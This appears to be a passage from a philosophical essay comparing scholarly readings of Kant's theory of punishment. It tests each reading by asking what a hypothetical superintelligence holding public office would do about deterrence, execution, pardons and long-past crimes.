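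A superintelligence that followed Byrd would therefore try to prevent crimes, whereas one with only a strict duty to punish would have no reason to stop a murder it was certain to avenge. But the superintelligence that followed Byrd might punish the people it failed to stop just as severely. According to Tunick, Byrd says at one point that the state must punish the guilty as it threatened to, although he complains that she does not defend this claim.

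### Tunick on what counts as a crime

Tunick agrees with Byrd that Kant has a deterrent reason for having punishment, but thinks she understates his retributivism. For Kant, guilt requires the state to punish and does not merely permit it. These claims are consistent if the reason for having a practice differs from the reasons for acting within it. A school might hold exams to make its pupils work, but the examiner still has to mark every script on its merits, including that of a girl who has since left. On this reading, the islanders must likewise punish the guilty even if doing so no longer deters anyone.

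Kant seems to spare the shipwrecked man, the mother and the officer, though each has killed. Tunick's solution is that the state should not regard an act as a crime if the threat of punishment could not have deterred it. On this reading, these people are not criminals, so sparing them is not an exception to the duty to punish every criminal.

One objection to this reading is that Kant describes the mother's and the officer's killings as punishable and doubts only whether the penalty can be death. Tunick also admits a deeper problem. If deterrence decides which acts are crimes, it is hard to see why justice is at stake when the state punishes them. And if the state must hang a man because he deserves it, desert looks like a second reason for having punishment, though Tunick had denied that Kant gives one.

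On this reading, a superintelligence would first determine whether a threat could have deterred acts of the kind in question. If so, it would impose exactly the punishment the person deserved, including death for murder; otherwise it would leave him alone. Better detection might even increase the number of people it punishes. Some wrongs may be impossible to deter today only because nobody could discover them, and a machine that could discover them would turn them into crimes.

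### Brooks on two kinds of law

Brooks, in *Kant's Theory of Punishment*, argues that Kant's remarks seem to conflict only because readers confuse two kinds of law. On his reading, violations of the moral law deserve retribution, while governments punish violations of positive law, which they make and enforce, for the sake of results. His best evidence is a 1792 letter to Johann Benjamin Erhard (11:398–399), in which Kant writes that punishments would be categorically necessary in a moral world governed by God, but that their necessity is "only hypothetical" where human beings govern. This means that punishment is necessary only as a means to some aim of the ruler's, though desert still guides his choice of punishment.

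Brooks accepts the lenient consequences of his reading. He holds that a sovereign acts justly under positive law if he grants a pardon that does good, and that Kant is speaking of morality when he calls pardons the greatest injustice. In a footnote, Brooks suggests that Kant's islanders might not have to execute their last murderer, since they no longer have a community to preserve.

But the passages Brooks assigns to morality are about courts and rulers. Kant calls the law of punishment a categorical imperative just after discussing punishment by a court. The murderer on the island is in prison, which, as Tunick points out, makes it hard to read that passage as being about moral punishment. Kant's limit on pardons applies to sovereigns. Brooks in effect gives a private letter more weight than a book Kant published five years later, when the reverse would be more natural.

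A superintelligence that agreed with Brooks would punish only when it expected some benefit, so it could leave most old murderers unpunished. But Brooks also thinks that societies begin by punishing for the sake of results and should give retribution a larger role as they develop, until they punish strictly as the moral law requires. A machine that had abolished poverty and reformed the courts might decide that its society had reached this stage, and would then punish more harshly than before.

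Other readings abandon retribution altogether. *A New Reading of Kant's Theory of Punishment*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that Kant's conception of the state leaves no room for a political community that gives people what they morally deserve, and proposes a deterrent theory instead. *Kantianism, Consequentialism and Deterrence* argues that the humanity formula, correctly interpreted, allows punishment as a deterrent. A machine persuaded by these arguments would have no duty to punish for punishment's own sake. But it also could no longer object that a punishment is undeserved, so it would need some other reason not to give a teenage shoplifter twenty years when that would deter others.

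### Ripstein and the supremacy of law

In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein argues that punishment upholds the supremacy of public law over private choices. Suppose a woman steals a bicycle and a court makes her return it, so that its owner has lost nothing. If returning it is the worst that can happen to her, the law against theft binds her only when she feels like obeying it. The threat of punishment upholds the law's supremacy before a crime, and carrying out the threat upholds it afterwards, so Ripstein doesn't have to choose between deterrence and retribution. Jacobsen quotes a similar view, on which deterrence and retribution are both part of what makes up a system of equal freedom under law.

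This fits Kant's definition of crime as a breach of public law and his argument that force may hinder a hindrance to freedom. It also fits the shipwreck case. As Campbell reports, Ripstein thinks that a state makes a real threat only if its words could guide the person they are addressed to. No law could guide a drowning man, so the state has not threatened him and may not punish him. Campbell replies that Ripstein still has to explain why threats must guide action. Campbell's own explanation is his requirement that people be able to follow the law.

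Ripstein's account is less helpful on how much to punish. A week in prison would show the bicycle thief that the law applies to her whether she likes it or not, and so would a year. If the aim is to keep the law supreme, perhaps a public conviction and a modest fine would be enough even for serious crimes. A defender could say that more serious defiance of the law requires a heavier punishment, but this brings back the problem of measuring equality between crime and punishment.

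On Ripstein's view, a superintelligence that held public office would have to punish, even if nobody else would be deterred. Without an office, it could not rightfully punish, because it would be placing its own choice above public law, as a thief does.

### Holtman's civic respect and the traditional reply

Sarah Holtman bases punishment on the respect that citizens owe one another. In Campbell's summary, she requires a just punishment to acknowledge the victim's loss, express respect for the criminal, deter future crimes, and take account of the criminal's state of mind, which may have made threats ineffective. Holtman appeals to Kant's view that the state exists to secure outer freedom. Since the state can give people only outward incentives, its punishments must be at least partly deterrent.

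Suppose a woman kills her husband after he has beaten her for ten years. A superintelligence that followed Holtman would hold a public trial so that his family could hear the state acknowledge his death as a wrong. It would hold the woman answerable for killing him. But it would consider whether ten years of fear had left her able to respond to a legal threat, and it might greatly reduce her sentence.

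Campbell argues that Holtman's second and fourth requirements conflict if we accept Kant's explanation of them. Kant thinks that respecting a killer means giving her exactly the punishment her deed deserves, which rules out mercy on account of her fear. Holtman can avoid the conflict because she does not rely on Kant's explanation and denies that any of her requirements is straightforwardly retributive. But the further she departs from his reasons, the more her theory replaces his.

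Defenders of the traditional reading think Kant meant what he said. Shell, in *Kant on Punishment*, calls his theory "unabashedly retributive" and contrasts him with liberals such as Hobbes, Locke and Beccaria, who justified punishment only by the harm it prevents. Jacobsen's chapter *Close encounter* quotes Allen Wood as having "no doubt" that the retributive reading is correct. According to Jacobsen, Wood thinks Kant has no objection when legislators and judges also use punishment to deter crime or improve offenders, which would explain why Kant mentions deterrence so often. On this view, desert justifies the punishment, and deterrence is a welcome further use of it.

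This is a strong reply, because it is almost exactly what Kant says at 6:331. Vilhauer, who dislikes Kant's retributivism, reads the *Doctrine of Right* in much the same way. The shipwrecked man remains a problem, since he is culpable and Kant still forbids courts to punish him. Campbell describes Pickering's further proposal that the state may not use force if we can know a priori (independently of experience) that it could not prevent any wrong. Campbell objects that executing the man might well prevent other crimes, so the proposal doesn't explain why he goes free. Vilhauer thinks that some of these inconsistencies are genuine and that Kant was careless about details. That seems likely, but the traditional reading still fits 6:331–333 better.

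### Kantians against the death penalty

Someone can accept that Kant was a retributivist but still deny that his principles require executions. Yost, who defends Kant's argument, finds two strategies among critics such as Schwarzschild, Merle, Potter and Hill. Some deny that retribution calls for execution, usually because they doubt that the ius talionis is coherent. Others argue that execution violates a moral limit on what the state may do to anyone, whatever that person deserves.

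Kant's remarks about forfeiture help with the second strategy. He says that a person can lose all dignity through his own crime (6:329–330), and even that a criminal has forfeited his personality (6:358). Vilhauer replies that the forfeiture can't be total, because if criminals had no rights left, no punishment could be a crime against them, yet Kant says that some punishments would be (6:363). Vilhauer concludes that there must be a core of personality that nobody can forfeit, and uses it to explain why Kant forbids quartering. An abolitionist can ask why this core doesn't protect the murderer's life as well. Kant clearly thought that it didn't, but he never says what the core includes.

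Matthew Altman, as Vilhauer reports, argues from the social contract. Kant replied to Beccaria that citizens can agree to a penal law because they can avoid committing crimes. Altman objects that they can't be sure of avoiding a wrongful conviction, so even if murderers deserve to die, a rational citizen has reason to keep the death penalty out of the contract.

This argument works better against human courts than against a superintelligence. At the 2024 homicide rate, a person's chance of being murdered is about one in 20,000 a year. If a machine executed 400 innocent people a year out of eight billion, the chance of being one of them would be about one in 20 million. If executing murderers prevented one more murder in a thousand than imprisoning them did, it would save about 410 lives a year, so a citizen who cared only about staying alive would be very slightly safer with executions. She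 might still think it worse to be killed by her own government, and she could point out that a machine can release a prisoner when it discovers its mistake.

Even if Kant's duty to punish did not require the death penalty, a superintelligence enforcing it would have to imprison every murderer it found. If six million living people have killed someone in the last twenty years, jailing all of them could increase the world's prison population by as much as half.

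Jean-Christophe Merle, in *A Kantian critique of Kant's theory of punishment* (2000), goes further, arguing that Kant's penal theory is inconsistent with his own concept of law. He proposes rehabilitation and special deterrence, which means deterring the offender himself from reoffending. In a later book, Merle denies that Kant held even a mixed position. His proposal would rule out executions, because a dead offender cannot be rehabilitated. But a superintelligence might rehabilitate a thief by altering his brain until he no longer wanted to steal. Jacobsen cautions that morality for Kant consists in giving the law to oneself, which limits how much punishment can contribute to anyone's ethical progress. The altered thief would be harmless but no better morally, and the superintelligence would have interfered with his ends, though Kant says nobody can force ends on another person.

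### Vilhauer's ideal abolitionism

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A316–317/B373–374), Kant describes a constitution that allows each person the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's. He writes that punishment would become rarer the closer a state came to this idea, and he finds it quite reasonable to say, as Plato does, that a perfect state would need none. He doubts that any state will become perfect but thinks legislators should aim for it.

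Vilhauer builds an alternative theory of punishment from this remark and from Kant's admission in the same book that nobody can know how far people's actions are free. According to lecture notes from the 1790s, Kant demanded the utmost certainty before anyone imputes a crime, and forbade even the slightest gamble with another person's rights (27:566). If courts can't know that a murderer could have acted differently, they can't meet this standard. Kant later claimed that the moral law proves people are free, because they can do what they ought to do. Vilhauer considers this a weak argument that exceeds the limits Kant had set on knowledge.

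Vilhauer therefore drops desert and asks what punishments people would consent to. He borrows John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. In Vilhauer's version, they assume that they are as likely to be among the punished as among the people whom punishment protects. They would want no punishment at all, so they would first spend money on education, jobs, drug treatment and voluntary therapy. But if they abolished punishment before these measures had worked, they might end up in a state of nature. They would therefore accept fines and ankle monitors for thieves, with public insurance for victims, and prison for violent offenders who were still dangerous. The prisons would offer education, meaningful work and contact with family, and would be just unpleasant enough that people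 wouldn't commit crimes to get in. Nobody would agree to the death penalty.

This is quite a stretch as an interpretation of the first *Critique*. Kant says that punishment would become rare in a good state, presumably because crime would. He doesn't say that a good state would let criminals off, and Vilhauer grants that any theory of punishment can be combined with the hope that nobody will need to be punished. Vilhauer's equal odds also look arbitrary if only one person in fifty commits a serious crime. He replies that when a practice benefits some people at the expense of others, it is fair to give both sides equal weight. He concedes that without desert, it remains unfair to punish some people and not others, which is why he regards every punishment as temporary.

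A superintelligence that adopted this theory would release every prisoner who was no longer dangerous and execute nobody. It would also have to be careful about how it prevented crime, since people choosing from Vilhauer's original position would know that it would be watching them too. Vilhauer warns that a state that relied entirely on surveillance and militarised police would make the whole world a prison, and that even ticklebots might be sinister if a police state used them.

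### Deterrence when the enforcer misses almost nothing

If the purpose of punishment is to deter, an enforcer that solves nearly every crime can impose much milder punishments. On a simple model, the expected penalty for a crime is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose the police catch one burglar in ten and courts send each one caught to prison for twenty months. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 20, or two months. If a machine caught every burglar, a two-month sentence would produce the same expected penalty.

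Murder sentences could not be cut as much, because courts already convict murderers more often than that. With four convictions for every ten victims, a thirty-year sentence means an expected twelve years for each killing, so a machine that convicted every killer could match that with a twelve-year sentence. At Europe's rate of about eight in ten, it would need a 24-year sentence.

The model assumes that people treat a one-in-ten chance of a twenty-month sentence the same as a certain two-month sentence. Many criminals probably pay little attention to small risks. If so, certain punishment would deter them more, and the machine could set even lower penalties. But the penalty also has to outweigh what the criminal expects to gain. If a thief can make £500 and the police catch one thief in ten, the penalty has to be more than £5,000 to make theft unprofitable. With certain detection, anything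 over £500 is enough. The machine could make him return the goods and pay a little extra, which is close to Kant's remark that a thief steals from himself.

A mild and certain penalty may look like a price. Kant's rich man, who pays a fine for the pleasure of insulting someone, would welcome knowing the exact amount in advance. A deterrence theorist would raise the fine until he stopped. Ripstein could add that the rich man is wrong to treat the fine as a price, because the law still forbids the insult.

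A mixed theory allows the machine to reduce sentences if it treats desert only as an upper limit. Any punishment beyond what deterrence requires is then needless suffering, so the burglar should serve two months even if he deserves twenty. The machine should also spare murderers if a guaranteed prison sentence would deter people as well as execution. But Tunick thinks that Kant requires exactly the deserved punishment, and he attributes the same view to Byrd. On that reading, the burglar serves twenty months and the murderer is executed, however good the machine is at catching people. For a superintelligence, the choice between these two versions of the mixed theory could matter more than the choice between a mixed theory and a purely retributive one.

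### Threats already made and crimes long past

Under Kant's principle of publicity, a machine must either intend to carry out its threats or withdraw them. By this principle, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim would fail once everyone knew it (8:381). Vilhauer uses the principle to argue against framing scapegoats. It also rules out bluffing to deter people, since nobody fears a threat they know is empty.

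Suppose the superintelligence means its threats, and a man commits murder anyway. A mixed theorist might say that it must punish him so that other people will go on believing its threats. This reason no longer applies if nobody would ever find out that it had spared him. Secrecy makes no difference if the reason is instead fairness to others it has punished, or the man's defiance of the law. So a mixed theory does not automatically require punishment once a threat has failed, and an interpreter who thinks it does needs one of these further reasons.

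Suppose the superintelligence becomes so good at preventing crime that it withdraws its threats of punishment. Locks recognise burglars, poisons no longer work, and perhaps people receive small rewards for keeping the law. Brooks says Kant found such rewards more in harmony with morality than punishment. A man who murdered his brother twenty years ago is still at large, but he is no danger to anyone and there is nobody left to deter.

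Neither Brooks's reading nor Vilhauer's alternative gives the machine a reason to punish this man. Ripstein's reading probably does, since the man broke the law while it was in force and has so far succeeded in exempting himself from it. Tunick's answer is less clear. He thinks a state must apply its practice of punishment uniformly, which counts in favour of punishing the man. But he also suspects that reasons for punishing someone should have some connection with the reasons for having punishment, and in this case they no longer do. Pickering's condition would not protect the man, because even if the machine is certain that punishing him would prevent nothing, it knows this from experience and not a priori.

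Readings that emphasise threats limit what the machine may do to a man who killed his brother twenty years ago. If he did so in a country without a death penalty, the law threatened him with prison. A later threat of death could not have guided him, so on Byrd's or Ripstein's view the machine should not execute him. Since most countries have abolished the death penalty, this limit would spare a large share of the long-ago murderers whom a strict enforcer would kill.

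The table shows what each view would have a superintelligence do if it held public office. Many of the entries are inferences.

| View | Must it punish? | How severely? | May it execute? | May it pardon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional reading (Shell, Wood) | Yes | Equal to the crime | Yes, and it must execute murderers | Only for wrongs against the ruler |
| Byrd's mixed theory | Yes, if a threat could have guided the criminal | As threatened, within what he deserves | Yes, if the law threatened death | Not once the threat applies |
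| Tunick | Yes, if threats can deter acts of that kind | Exactly as deserved | Yes | Only reduced sentences, to save the state |
| Brooks | Only if it does some good | As results require, with desert as a guide | Only if it does some good | Yes, if the results are good |
| Ripstein | Yes, to keep the law supreme | Unclear | Only if the law threatened death | Rarely |
| Holtman | Yes, but with room for excuses | Enough to acknowledge the loss and deter | Probably not | It may reduce sentences |
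| Retributivists who reject execution | Yes | As deserved, short of death | No | Only for wrongs against the ruler |
| Merle | Only to stop reoffending | Until the offender is safe to release | No | Yes, once he is safe |
| Vilhauer | Only until prevention works | As little as possible | No | Yes |
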